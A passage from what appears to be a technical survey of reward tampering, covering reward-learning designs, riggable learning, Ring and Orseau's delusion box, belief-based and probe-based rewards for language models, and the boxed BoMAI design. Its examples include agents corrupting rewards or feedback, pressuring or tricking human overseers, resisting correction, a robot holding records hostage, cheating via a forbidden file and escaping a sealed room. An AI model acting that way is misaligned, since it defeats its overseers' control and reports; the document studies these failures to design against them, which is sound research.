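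*Uninformative* means the parameter gives the agent no useful information about the rest of the world. If the owner lowers the rock setting to −2 only when she has seen another diamond nearby, the agent can use the new setting to decide whether to search. It therefore gains by making sure that she keeps updating the parameter and that nothing interferes with her updates.

*State-based* means that the present reward function scores only the rest of the state, not the future parameter. If the program also gives a bonus of 5 per step whenever the rock setting is +1, then under the present function the agent scores 6 by switching the setting and bringing only the diamond, and 1 by leaving the setting alone. The agent tampers because its present reward function rewards the change itself.

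The first assumption corresponds to a missing arrow from the parameter to the next state, and the third to a missing arrow from the future parameter to the agent's score. If the second assumption also holds, the agent's future observation of the parameter is a useless information link. Removing that link leaves no path from the agent's action to the agent's score through the future parameter.

### When the reward function comes from feedback

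Designers often can't write down the reward function, so they have the agent learn it from people while it works. The people's feedback then determines the implemented reward function, and the agent can tamper with it by influencing that feedback. For example, a robot that finds rocks more easily than diamonds could ask its owner a leading question that she will almost certainly answer with "rocks".

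The 2019 version adds an expert and a fool to the grid. Each intended parameter is set randomly to +1 or −1 before each episode. When visited, the expert tells the agent the correct settings, while the fool always says +1 for both. A simple reward model adopts whichever settings the agent is told. With one diamond and three rocks, the rewards per step are as follows.

| Intended settings (diamond, rock) | Observed and intended reward after asking the expert | Observed reward after asking the fool | Intended reward after asking the fool |
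|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| −1, +1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| Average | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The standard agent asks the fool for feedback. Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering because the agent picks the feedback that makes reward easiest to get, even though it only chooses whom to ask and never touches the reward program.

Current-reward-function optimisation has mixed results here. If the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it feedback, an aware agent runs from both to keep its present settings. Once one of them has caught it, it runs only from the other. An agent that is supposed to learn from people therefore has a motive to stop them teaching it. An unaware agent has no such motive, but it also has no reason to look for the expert, so it will learn the right settings only if it is more likely to run into the expert than the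 fool.

### Learning the intended reward directly

An agent can avoid both problems if feedback is only evidence about the reward function and does not determine it. In *direct learning*, the agent maximises the expected value of

R(S_t; Θ\*) + R(S_{t+1}; Θ\*) + … + R(S_m; Θ\*).

The agent never observes Θ\*, so it may not know how much reward it has earned even after the episode ends. Like the CR agent of 2017, it starts with a prior, here over the possible values of Θ\*, and updates that prior by Bayes' rule. The update requires a *likelihood*, the probability of each piece of feedback given the intended parameter and the situation in which the feedback arrives. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning works on the same principle.

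No arrow runs from the feedback to Θ\*, so the agent can't change its reward function by changing the feedback. It also can't plan to shift its beliefs in a chosen direction, because the average of its possible future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, always equals its present belief. If the agent already knows that the fool will say +1 for both, it learns nothing when the fool says so.

In the grid, the agent initially estimates the reward for each object at zero, because +1 and −1 are equally likely. It expects an average reward of 0 per step if it asks nobody or asks the fool, and 2 if it asks the expert, so it asks the expert and follows the answer. Unlike the unaware agent, it gains by keeping the expert available, and it may delay an irreversible action until it has learned more.

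### Learning from what would have happened

The other approach keeps the simple reward model but gives it different feedback. In *counterfactual learning*, the designers choose a fixed *safe policy*, and the agent optimises the reward function that people's feedback would have produced if it had followed that policy. To evaluate a plan, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the states and feedback that would follow from the plan.
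2. It uses them to update its beliefs about the environment and about what the users want.
3. It predicts the feedback that it would have received under the safe policy.
4. It gives this imagined feedback to the simple reward model, which produces a parameter.
5. It scores the predicted states from step 1 with that parameter.

If the safe policy stays in the left half of the grid, it can reach only the expert. However often the agent visits the fool, the fool's answers do not affect the scores, because the agent would not have heard them under the safe policy. If the agent asks the expert, it learns something useful, because the expert would have given the same answer under the safe policy. The agent therefore also averages 2 per step.

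Designers might get a safe policy by training an agent to modest competence in a sealed simulation. The reward model can then take the feedback imagined under that policy at face value, because the policy does not tamper with it. The agent still needs a model of how people give feedback, but the result depends less on how the designers represent the intended parameter.

The 2019 version compares the designs with a small calculation. The users want diamonds and have told the agent so, and the agent has two actions left. An attempt to fetch a diamond succeeds a quarter of the time, an attempt to fetch a rock always succeeds, and the fool is assumed always to say "rock". Each fetch of the rewarded object earns 1. Trying twice for a diamond has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 under every design. Asking the fool and then fetching a rock earns the standard agent 1, because its reward depends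 on the latest feedback. The unaware, direct and counterfactual agents all expect 0 from that plan, so they try for the diamond. The direct agent gets this right only if its likelihood correctly treats the fool's answer as uninformative.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues give general conditions under which an agent can manipulate what it learns. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it assigns to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations.

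Their example is a child who asks one parent which career to choose. Whatever the parent says becomes the child's reward function. The banker function gives 10 and the doctor function gives 1, because they assume that a banker's rewards are easier to get. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents are likely to say:

- **Both parents always agree, and either answer is equally likely.** The process is *uninfluenceable*, because the state of the world has already determined the answer and the child only finds out what it is.
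- **The mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The process is *riggable*, because the child chooses its reward function by choosing whom to ask.
- **Each parent independently says either with equal probability.** The process is *unriggable*, because the chance of each career is one half whichever parent the child asks. But it is still influenceable.

Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

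P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

The history then affects the result only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The average of P(μ | h) over all the histories a policy might produce is the agent's initial probability for μ. The expected reward function is therefore the same for every policy, which is the definition of unriggable. So every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

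The case of independent parents shows that the reverse can fail. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain of the banker function, so the rule would have to assign that function to this world. If it asks the father instead, the rule would have to assign the doctor function to the same world, but a fixed rule cannot assign both.

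An unriggable process can still allow serious manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose colour depends on a coin toss. Normally it gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that reverses this, so that it gets 1 if its own side loses. The reward functions "white wins" and "black wins" each have a probability of one half whether or not it takes the action, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program takes the action and then deliberately loses.

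They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, on a large enough set of environments, that has the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same optimal behaviour. But the new process may learn about strange reward functions. In the example of the independent parents, it assigns the world where both say "banker" a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The equivalence therefore does not make an unriggable process safe.

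A riggable learning process can make an agent accept a loss under every reward function that it might learn. Suppose the agent learns its reward function by asking one parent. The mother will say "banker", which offers a reward of 10, and the father will say "doctor", which offers 1. If asking the mother reduces the agent's reward by 1, the agent still asks her, because it gets 9 instead of 1. Yet asking her rather than the father lowers the banker reward from 10 to 9 and the doctor reward from 1 to 0. "Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" proves that this can happen, after a suitable relabelling of the reward functions, exactly when the process is riggable.

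### The career example on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested these predictions with Q-learning on a four-by-three grid. Money is one step north of the agent, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks neither parent, it uses the average of the two functions.

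The experiment compared a standard agent with a counterfactual agent, each trained 1,000 times. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go straight to the mother, which makes the mother's answer correct by definition. The table gives the value of the policy each agent learned.

| What the parents say | What the standard agent does | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
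|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, unknown in advance | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks to the mother even though it already knows what she will say, because the process gives it the banker function only after she has spoken. In the second row, it avoids a question whose answer would lower its reward. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer, and half the time he disagrees with the mother.

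The low value in the third row depends on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were the standard, the agent's policy would be worth 5.2. The first two rows are stronger evidence of a fault in the learning process. Going straight to the money is better than the detour under both reward functions, and in the second row both parents would have told the agent to choose the stethoscope.

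### The costs of learning designs

Armstrong and colleagues classify both direct and counterfactual learning as uninfluenceable, so the agent can't steer what it learns, but it can still learn the wrong thing. A direct learner depends heavily on its likelihood, which, as Kumar and colleagues pointed out, the designers have to choose in advance. If the designers overlook the fool's habit and give the fool the same credibility as the expert, the agent expects an average of 2 per step from asking either one. If the fool is closer, the agent asks the fool, hears +1 twice and brings everything. It then expects 4 per step, but the intended reward averages 0.

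A mistake of this kind can also make an agent ignore its users. If the agent is certain that the rock setting is +1, no later complaint about rocks can change that belief, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The agent has to explain the complaint in some other way, such as a slip of the tongue. Ryan Carey's 2018 criticism of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning gives examples in which the designers' errors remove the agent's incentive to follow a shutdown command.

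The 2019 version of the tampering paper cites this criticism and proposes a partial remedy. Designers can make the likelihood modifiable and the agent unaware of future changes to it. The agent still plans to learn from feedback, but it does not resist corrections to how it interprets that feedback. This combines direct learning with the indifference of the unaware agent. The remedy works only if users notice the error, and like the unaware agent, this agent does not protect whatever it is indifferent to.

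Counterfactual learning can also lead an agent to ignore updates, because real feedback matters only if the agent's model connects it to what people would have said under the safe policy. If the safe policy keeps the agent in an empty corner, nobody would have said anything, and the reward model has nothing to learn from. The agent can't fix this by asking a better question. Everitt and Hutter suggest a safe policy that explores at random or seeks information, but a policy that visits every part of the environment would also meet the fool.

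Both designs leave the agent with a motive to get information from people. In the grid, the expert's answer raises the expected reward from 0 to 2 per step, so the agent will give up almost 2 per step to get it. Everitt and colleagues consider this motive usually desirable. But if the expert would rather not answer, an agent that doesn't yet know how much people dislike questioning could pester or corner the expert. The agent gains more from people's answers when it is less certain about what they want.

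Making a learning process safe from manipulation also conflicts with making it easy to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. An uninfluenceable process avoids this only if the designers settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

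An agent with no motive to tamper can still get stuck with bad feedback. Everitt and Hutter call this an *indirect* incentive. If an agent accidentally corrupts its feedback and the reward model scores the accident as good, the agent will repeat it. As a remedy, they propose the cross-checking that decoupled feedback allows.

### Changes between 2018 and 2021

Most of these designs appeared in the 2018 report under different names.

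| Design | Name in 2018 | Name in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging futures by the present reward function | Simulation optimisation | Current-RF optimisation |
| Planning around a change of goal | Self-corruption awareness | TI-awareness (for "time-inconsistency") |
| Ignoring a change of goal | Self-corruption unawareness | TI-unawareness |
| Using only the feedback received so far | Stationary reward function | TI-unaware reward modelling, if the agent also ignores future changes |
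| Learning the intended reward directly | Integrated Bayesian reward predictor | Uninfluenceable reward modelling |
| Using the feedback that a safe policy would have produced | Counterfactual reward function | Counterfactual reward modelling |

The 2018 report grouped its examples by the source of the reward: a fixed program, a person who rewards the agent by hand, or a function that the agent learns as it works. It found rewards given by hand the least promising. In one example, a household robot can't forge its owner's reward signal because the remote control needs her fingerprint, so it takes her vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever she gives it less than the maximum reward.

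The report also included a corruption test similar to the rule in Everitt and Hutter's 2016 paper. The test allows the agent to follow only policies that leave the reward model's expected future beliefs equal to its present ones. But if the agent can predict exactly what the reward model will learn, there may be no policy that passes. The 2019 version does not list this test among its solutions.

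The 2019 version treated tampering with the reward function, the feedback and the reward function's input as separate problems. It added the rocks-and-diamonds grids and used causal influence diagrams to support its claims. By 2021, Everitt and colleagues had merged feedback tampering into reward function tampering, since feedback matters only through the function it produces. They also replaced the term "incentives" with "instrumental goals" and named the three assumptions behind the result for unaware agents.

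## Preventing an agent from falsifying what its reward function sees

The designs in the previous section protect the reward function but not its input. An agent that judges possible futures by its current reward function can still gain by giving that function false information about the world. Ring and Orseau described this problem in 2011 with a device they called the *delusion box*. They noted that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine design would not stop an agent from using it.

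### The delusion box

The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent's senses. With each action, the agent supplies a program that the box runs on the next observation before the agent receives it. At first the program leaves every observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four idealised agents, all modelled on AIXI, that differ in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
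|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | A reward that arrives as part of each observation | Yes; it sets the reward to 1 |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Yes; it produces the observations that count as success |
| Prediction seeker | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Yes; it replaces the world with a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge seeker | Information about its environment | Not consistently; the box's output comes from its own program and tells it nothing new |

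The reward maximiser doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. If r is 0.8, this threshold is about 0.83. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent explores enough to become this confident. They present these results as arguments rather than full proofs.

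They also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's code. The box supplies the maximum reward as long as the code stays intact, so under certain conditions the optimal reward maximiser behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its code.

### A model of input tampering

To model the problem, Everitt and colleagues use a partially observed MDP, in which neither the agent nor the reward function has direct access to the state. Both receive an observation

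O_t = O(S_t; Θᴼ_t),

where Θᴼ_t describes how the observation depends on the features of the world that matter for the task. The path A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂ runs from the agent's action through this relationship to its reward. A standard agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function's input (Claim 6).

Some changes to Θᴼ are harmless. For example, a robot changes what its camera shows whenever it turns its head. Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it takes the relationship between the state and the observation outside its intended range. They define this relationship by the task-relevant features of the state, not the full state. If a robot hangs a picture in front of its camera, the camera still correctly shows what is in front of it, but the image no longer indicates whether the floor is clean.

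The example is another version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to its right, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. The grid has one real diamond, and bringing it to the goal area earns 1 per step. Each time the agent visits a special tile, a fake diamond is added to one of the four visible positions, like a picture taped to part of a camera lens. The fakes move with the agent, and trying to add a fifth removes them all. The agent earns the most by adding four fakes and then going to the goal area, where it gets up to 4 per step if all the visible tiles lie inside the area, while the intended reward is 0.

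Current-reward-function optimisation doesn't help here, because the present reward function also gives a reward of 4 for four apparent diamonds. A designer can't easily apply the same idea to the observations either, by scoring futures with the present Θᴼ. In the 2019 version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that the relationship between the world and an observation is usually highly complex and outside the designer's control, so the agent can't query it as it can the reward function.

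### Shared and separate observations

If the agent and the reward function receive the same observations, the agent can't falsify what the reward function sees without also falsifying what it sees itself. It may then miss information it needs to earn later rewards. In the diagram, this effect follows the path from O_t through the next action A_t to the reward R_{t+1}. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can cover that camera without blocking its own view, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper.

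Ring and Orseau's agents illustrate both cases. The reward maximiser can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone, so it still receives information about the world. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace the observations.

Sharing observations with the reward function weakens an agent's motive to falsify them but doesn't always remove it. The grid agent shares its view with the reward function, but it needs little information once it knows the way to the goal area, so it may still have a reason to falsify that view. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* gives conditions under which tampering always yields more observed reward than acting honestly. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one action, available in every state, always produces an observed reward of 1. If no honest action can earn more than r on average, with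 r below 1, the tampering action beats every honest one by at least 1 − r, however little the agent values the future. Such an agent needs no information about the world, so sharing its observations would not deter it.

### Rewarding the whole history

A reward function that receives only the latest observation can't distinguish a real diamond from a picture. A *history-based* reward function receives every action and observation so far:

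R_t = R(O₁, A₁, …, O_t, A_t; Θ_t).

By Claim 7, if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, there is a history-based reward function that avoids input tampering. The proof is that the history shows whether the agent has followed that policy at every step, so the function can withhold reward once the agent deviates. In the grid, such a function rewards an agent that takes one step up, moves right and then stops. An agent that goes to the picture tile gets no reward, whatever its camera shows afterwards.

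This proves very little in practice, because the designer needs to know the right policy to write the function, and could then program the agent to follow it. Reinforcement learning is useful when the designer can recognise success but doesn't know how to achieve it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The result also assumes that a suitable policy exists, which may not be true in an unknown or random environment, where the agent's observations might not tell it enough to do the task.

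A designer could use a less strict reward function, such as one that ignores all diamonds seen after a visit to the picture tile. This leaves the agent free to find its own route, but the designer has to anticipate every way the agent could falsify its view. The agent could also escape any penalty by replacing the reward function, so history-based rewards still need the protections from the previous section.

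### Rewarding what the agent believes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. He compares this with his concern for his dogs, whose happiness he judges by his belief that they are resting in the kitchen, out of his sight. A film on television changes what he sees but not what he believes about the dogs.

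In one of his two worked examples, the agent can see a switch that is on or off. The switch keeps its position for four steps, then is set again at random. The agent gets 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position and 0 otherwise. By watching the switch, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. It can also overwrite its view of the switch, but then it has to guess blindly and averages 0.5, so it leaves its view alone.

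In both of Hibbard's examples, the agent gains directly from accurate information because its utility depends on guessing correctly. Hibbard admits that examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents, and that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable world no longer needs to observe it.

The argument for the diamond gatherer is different, since more diamonds are always better for it. False observations would help it only if they deceived it, and it chooses its actions using its present model, which includes the fact that visiting the special tile produces pictures. It predicts that four visits would leave four pictures on its lens and no diamond in the goal area, so it expects a reward of 0.

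In 2019, Everitt and colleagues considered agents that could directly alter their own later beliefs. They compared this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let people believe that the world is perfect. Their agents have no motive to use such a machine, because they evaluate a plan by what they now believe would happen, not by what they would believe afterwards.

Planning with beliefs does not by itself stop an agent from tampering with its reward signal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that plans with probabilities over hidden states but maximises an ordinary reward signal. If rewiring the signal yields more than any genuine reward, the agent rewires it whenever it can, whatever it believes about the world.

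Errors in the model are a separate danger. The part of a system that searches for good plans may find one that scores well only because the model predicts its results wrongly. Everitt and colleagues don't count this as belief tampering by the whole agent, and they expect that it will usually make the agent ineffective. Such errors can still do harm, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer.

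### When the encoding of beliefs changes

A *belief state* B_t summarises what the agent has learned from its history, and a *belief-based* reward function takes B_t as input. The belief state may be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network, and its meaning depends on the *predictive model* that produces it.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two possible states. One predictive model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). Suppose state 1 means that the diamond is in the goal area, and the reward is the first number. Under the first model, an agent that has delivered the diamond receives 0.9. If the second model then replaces the first, the reward drops to 0.1 even though the diamond hasn't moved, and the agent now prefers to take the diamond out again to raise the reward. Either tampering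 or ordinary further training of the predictive model could cause this change.

This is the time-inconsistency of the previous section in a new place, and the same two kinds of agent respond to it differently:

- An aware agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model (Claim 8), so that its later actions serve its present objective. It may therefore resist training that would improve its predictions. It could also accept the new model if someone made a matching change to the reward function, here by having it read the second number.
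- An unaware agent has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model (Claim 9), because it plans as if the present model will guide all its later actions. But this doesn't stop the encoding from changing, so the designers still have to keep the reward function in step with the model.

Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, just as the reward function had to be private in the previous section.

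### Reading beliefs correctly

Claim 9 solves input tampering only if the reward function can correctly compute from the belief state whether the agent has done the task. If it rewards a belief about a picture of a diamond as if it were a belief about a diamond, the agent can earn reward by taping up pictures while knowing they are only pictures. Everitt and colleagues expect the problem to be solvable in principle, because an agent that doesn't tamper with its predictive model keeps a stable relationship between the world and its beliefs. Hibbard faced a similar difficulty. In his approach, the designer describes the relevant things in advance, for example "John Smith is healthy", and the agent has to find a match in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent may fail or have to keep exploring.

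The belief state must also contain the relevant information. Training a model only to predict observations does not encourage it to track a diamond that will never affect them. In the grid, tracking the diamond does help prediction, because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore that view by trying to add a fifth picture. A reward function can also encourage the agent to gather evidence by rewarding it only when it is confident that it has done the task.

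A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward function can capture any task that a belief-based one can. The advantage of using beliefs is that the agent has already condensed a long history into what it needs for planning.

### Combining the protections

Neither type of protection replaces the other. In a grid with both a picture tile and the tile that switches the rock setting, an agent with only a belief-based reward would ignore the pictures but might switch the setting, because it would then get a reward for rocks that really are in the goal area. An agent with only current-reward-function optimisation would leave the setting alone but tape up pictures.

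The combined agent of Everitt and colleagues is an unaware agent that uses both. At step t, it chooses the policy with the highest expected value of

R(B_{t+1}; Θ_t) + … + R(B_m; Θ_t),

where the predictive model in place at step t produces all the belief states. Like Θ_t, this model is already in place when the agent acts. It has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward under these assumptions:

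- The reward function and the predictive model are both private.
- The reward function scores only the belief state, and gives no bonus for changes to itself.
- Future changes to the reward function or the predictive model provide no useful information about the world, or the agent plans as if it will not use them as information.
- The belief state represents progress on the task, and the reward function reads it correctly.
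- The agent acts through well-defined channels and in fixed time steps. An agent that could speed up its own clock might collect more rewards while it was in a good situation.

The fourth assumption is probably the hardest to meet, because the designer must find the right concept inside a model that the agent has learned. An agent that learns the intended reward directly can also use belief-based rewards, but the designer must then define the intended task in terms of the agent's beliefs.

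### Rewards from a language model's beliefs

Some recent methods for training language models take part of the reward from a model's internal state. A model's reports may differ from its beliefs, and rewarding the reports is risky. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* let models grade their own work and used the grade as the reward. On a summarisation task, Llama-3.1-8B soon graded itself at about 0.95 but scored only about 0.05 on an outside measure of quality. When that measure was the reward instead, the model scored about 0.20 on it.

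In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used *probes*, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. They trained the probes to predict whether a stronger model with web search would judge that Gemma-3-12B had properly corrected or withdrawn a false claim, then used the probes' scores as part of the reward. The full system, which also detected doubtful claims and chose the best of 32 attempted corrections, reduced false claims by 58%. Without those two steps, the trained model reduced them by 10%.

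Prasad and colleagues took the probe readings from a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could not change the internal states that determined its reward. This resembles using an agent's current predictive model to judge possible futures. The model could still have learned to write text that misled the probes, but it learned to make better corrections instead. The researchers caution that this might change with more training.

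*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found an advantage in using a frozen copy of the model. In an arithmetic game, a model could get full marks by looking in a forbidden file. Penalising a particular pattern of internal activity reduced the rate of looking in the file to at most 0.4%. Models solved 71% of the problems honestly when the pattern came from a frozen copy, compared with 48% to 60% when it came from the model in training. This is only indirect evidence for Hibbard's proposal, because the method penalises a sign of cheating rather than rewarding a belief that the task is complete.

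*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) bases reward on a model's beliefs about the world. The model plays Twenty Questions, and its reward after each answer is the change in the log of the probability it assigns to the correct solution. If a question doubles this probability, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the model becomes more confident in a wrong solution and less confident in the right one, the reward is negative. The trainer must know the solution to compute this reward, whereas the designers of a diamond-gathering agent would have to judge its beliefs without knowing where the diamonds are.

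## A boxed agent that cares only about the current episode

Each design so far removes a particular motive for tampering. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) instead keep a plain reward maximiser and change its surroundings and time horizon so that power over the outside world can't raise the reward it maximises. They call such an agent *unambitious* and their design BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). The 2021 journal version refined the mathematics and added two variants.

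### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays a text of limited length on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. A program could give the reward for simple tasks, but the operator is there to judge things that no program can score, such as a research proposal. Cohen and colleagues do not count the operator as a safety measure.

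The room has one door, the computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave while the door is closed. The operator can press a button to leave at any time, but the computer ends the episode before the door opens. It fills the remaining steps with rewards of 0 and empty observations. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts a new episode. Each episode also has a time limit.

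For example, suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator leaves after step 60, having given an average reward of 0.8 per step. The episode's total reward is 48, and nothing that happens outside can add to it. In the next episode, BoMAI maximises only that episode's total.

### Why outside power does not help

In the causal graph of this set-up, an action affects the state of the room, including the operator, and the room determines the next observation and reward. The room affects the outside world only between episodes, so an action in episode 5 can influence rewards through the outside world only from episode 6 onward. BoMAI chooses its actions in episode 5 only for that episode's rewards, which they cannot affect through the outside world. It therefore has no instrumental control incentive on the outside world, and Cohen and colleagues present it as an exception to Omohundro's argument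 that capable agents tend to seek power.

Neither the sealed room nor the short horizon is enough without the other. An agent in the same room that maximised its reward over all episodes could persuade the operator to leave and arrange high rewards for later episodes. An agent that cared only about the current episode but had an internet connection could try to seize control of its rewards before the episode ended.

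BoMAI's design confines tampering to the room but does not prevent it. The operator's judgement is part of the reward process, and BoMAI can still gain by influencing it.

### Planning, and when to ask a mentor

Like AIXI, BoMAI starts with a prior over a huge class of *world-models*, programs that predict the next observation and reward from the history and the next action. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable world-model, whereas AIXI averages over all of them. It then follows the plan with the highest expected reward for that episode according to the chosen model.

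An agent that always follows its current best model may never find out that another plan works better, so it has to explore. Exploration can be dangerous if some mistakes are irreversible. In replies to comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a forum post that invited criticism of an early version of the paper, Michael Cohen wrote that the alternatives he had considered were unsafe because of their curiosity. An agent that explored in this way would have to try killing everyone to check whether doing so was rewarded.

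BoMAI therefore leaves exploration to a human *mentor*, a different person from the operator, who chooses all the actions for a whole episode. The probability that the mentor takes over is

p_exp = min{1, η · IG},

where η is a positive constant and IG is the *expected information gain*. This measures how far BoMAI expects an episode under the mentor to shift its probabilities, both for the world-models and for its hypotheses about how the mentor behaves.

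Suppose BoMAI assigns equal probability to two world-models, has no uncertainty about how the mentor behaves, and expects one mentor episode to settle which model is right. The expected information gain is log 2, or about 0.69, so if η is 0.1 the mentor takes over with probability 7%. If BoMAI instead assigns 99% probability to one model, the expected gain is 0.056 and the probability falls to about 0.6%.

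### Learning to match the mentor

The performance theorems assume that the true environment μ and the mentor's true policy πʰ are both among BoMAI's hypotheses. This holds if the world is computable and the hypotheses include all computable environments and policies. The prior must also have finite *entropy*, which means BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty.

The Limited Exploration Theorem states that the squares of the exploration probabilities have a finite expected sum:

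E[Σ p_exp²] ≤ η · Ent(w) / (w(πʰ) · w(μ)).

Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, and w(πʰ) and w(μ) are the prior probabilities of the mentor's policy and the true environment. The proof has four steps:

1. By definition, p_exp is at most η times the expected gain from a mentor episode, so that gain is at least p_exp/η.
2. The mentor takes over with probability p_exp, so the expected gain from the episode as a whole is at least p_exp²/η.
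3. BoMAI can't expect to gain more information in total than it lacks at the start. Averaged over all its hypotheses, the sum of p_exp² is therefore at most η · Ent(w).
4. The true combination of environment and mentor is one of these hypotheses and has weight w(πʰ) · w(μ) in the average. Dividing by this weight gives the bound for the true combination.

The exploration probability therefore tends to zero, but the mentor may still be needed indefinitely. If the probability in episode i were 1/i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, yet the mentor would handle about 14 of the first million episodes on average, and that expected number would grow without limit. The bound can also be enormous, since it includes a factor of 2^1000 if, for example, the true environment has a prior probability of 2^(−1000).

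Two further theorems show that the chosen world-model's predictions become accurate, both in episodes the mentor controls and in those where BoMAI follows its own plan. If the predictions about the mentor stayed wrong by some fixed amount, BoMAI would keep expecting to learn from mentor episodes, so the exploration probability would not tend to zero, contradicting the first theorem. For BoMAI's own plans, the result follows from Hutter's earlier proof that the most probable model's predictions approach the truth if the truth has a positive prior probability.

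The Human-Level Intelligence Theorem follows from these results. BoMAI always chooses a plan that its model rates at least as highly as the mentor's policy. If the model predicts totals of 75 for its own plan and 70 for the mentor, and both predictions are off by less than 1, BoMAI really does earn more. In general, its expected reward can fall short of the mentor's only by the two prediction errors, and these tend to zero. In symbols, if V is the expected reward in an episode,

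lim inf (V_BoMAI − V_mentor) ≥ 0,

with probability 1.

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, because they doubt that people learn everything they could from their observations. They suggest that, with enough relevant data, it could propose groundbreaking cancer research even if its mentor had no talent for the subject. But the theorem concerns only observed reward, so if an operator gives high rewards for bad proposals, BoMAI could match the mentor's reward while producing worse work.

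### The memory-cell hypothesis

The causal graph describes the real room, but BoMAI chooses actions using a learned world-model. Cohen and colleagues found that such a model could predict every past reward correctly and still give BoMAI a motive to influence the outside world.

The operator types a reward, and the computer stores it in a memory cell. One world-model may define the reward as the number the operator types, and another as the number the cell holds after the operator has left the room. If nobody has ever changed the cell, these numbers have always been the same, so both models fit the past equally well.

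They can still recommend different actions. Suppose a good answer would earn 0.8. BoMAI could instead write a worse answer, for which the operator would type only 0.5, but which tricks the operator into starting a process outside that eventually changes the stored reward to 1.

| Answer | Prediction if reward is what the operator types | Prediction if reward is what the cell later holds |
|---|---|---|
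| Good answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Answer that leads to a change in the cell | 0.5 | 1 |

If the second model is more probable, BoMAI chooses the trick. As with the CR agent of 2017, more experience doesn't help, because both models predict the same rewards for good answers. The accuracy theorems don't help either, because they cover only actions that BoMAI and the mentor actually take, and the models disagree about an action neither has taken. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal influence diagram with good properties does not guarantee good behaviour.

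A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* raised a similar possibility, that if an episode started badly, BoMAI might try to have copies of itself rerun it outside the room with high rewards. Cohen replied that a world-model could define reward as what a randomly chosen copy receives. But someone would have to leave the room to create the copies, so this model has the same form as the memory-cell model. BoMAI would also reject it as soon as two copies received different rewards.

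### A penalty on memory

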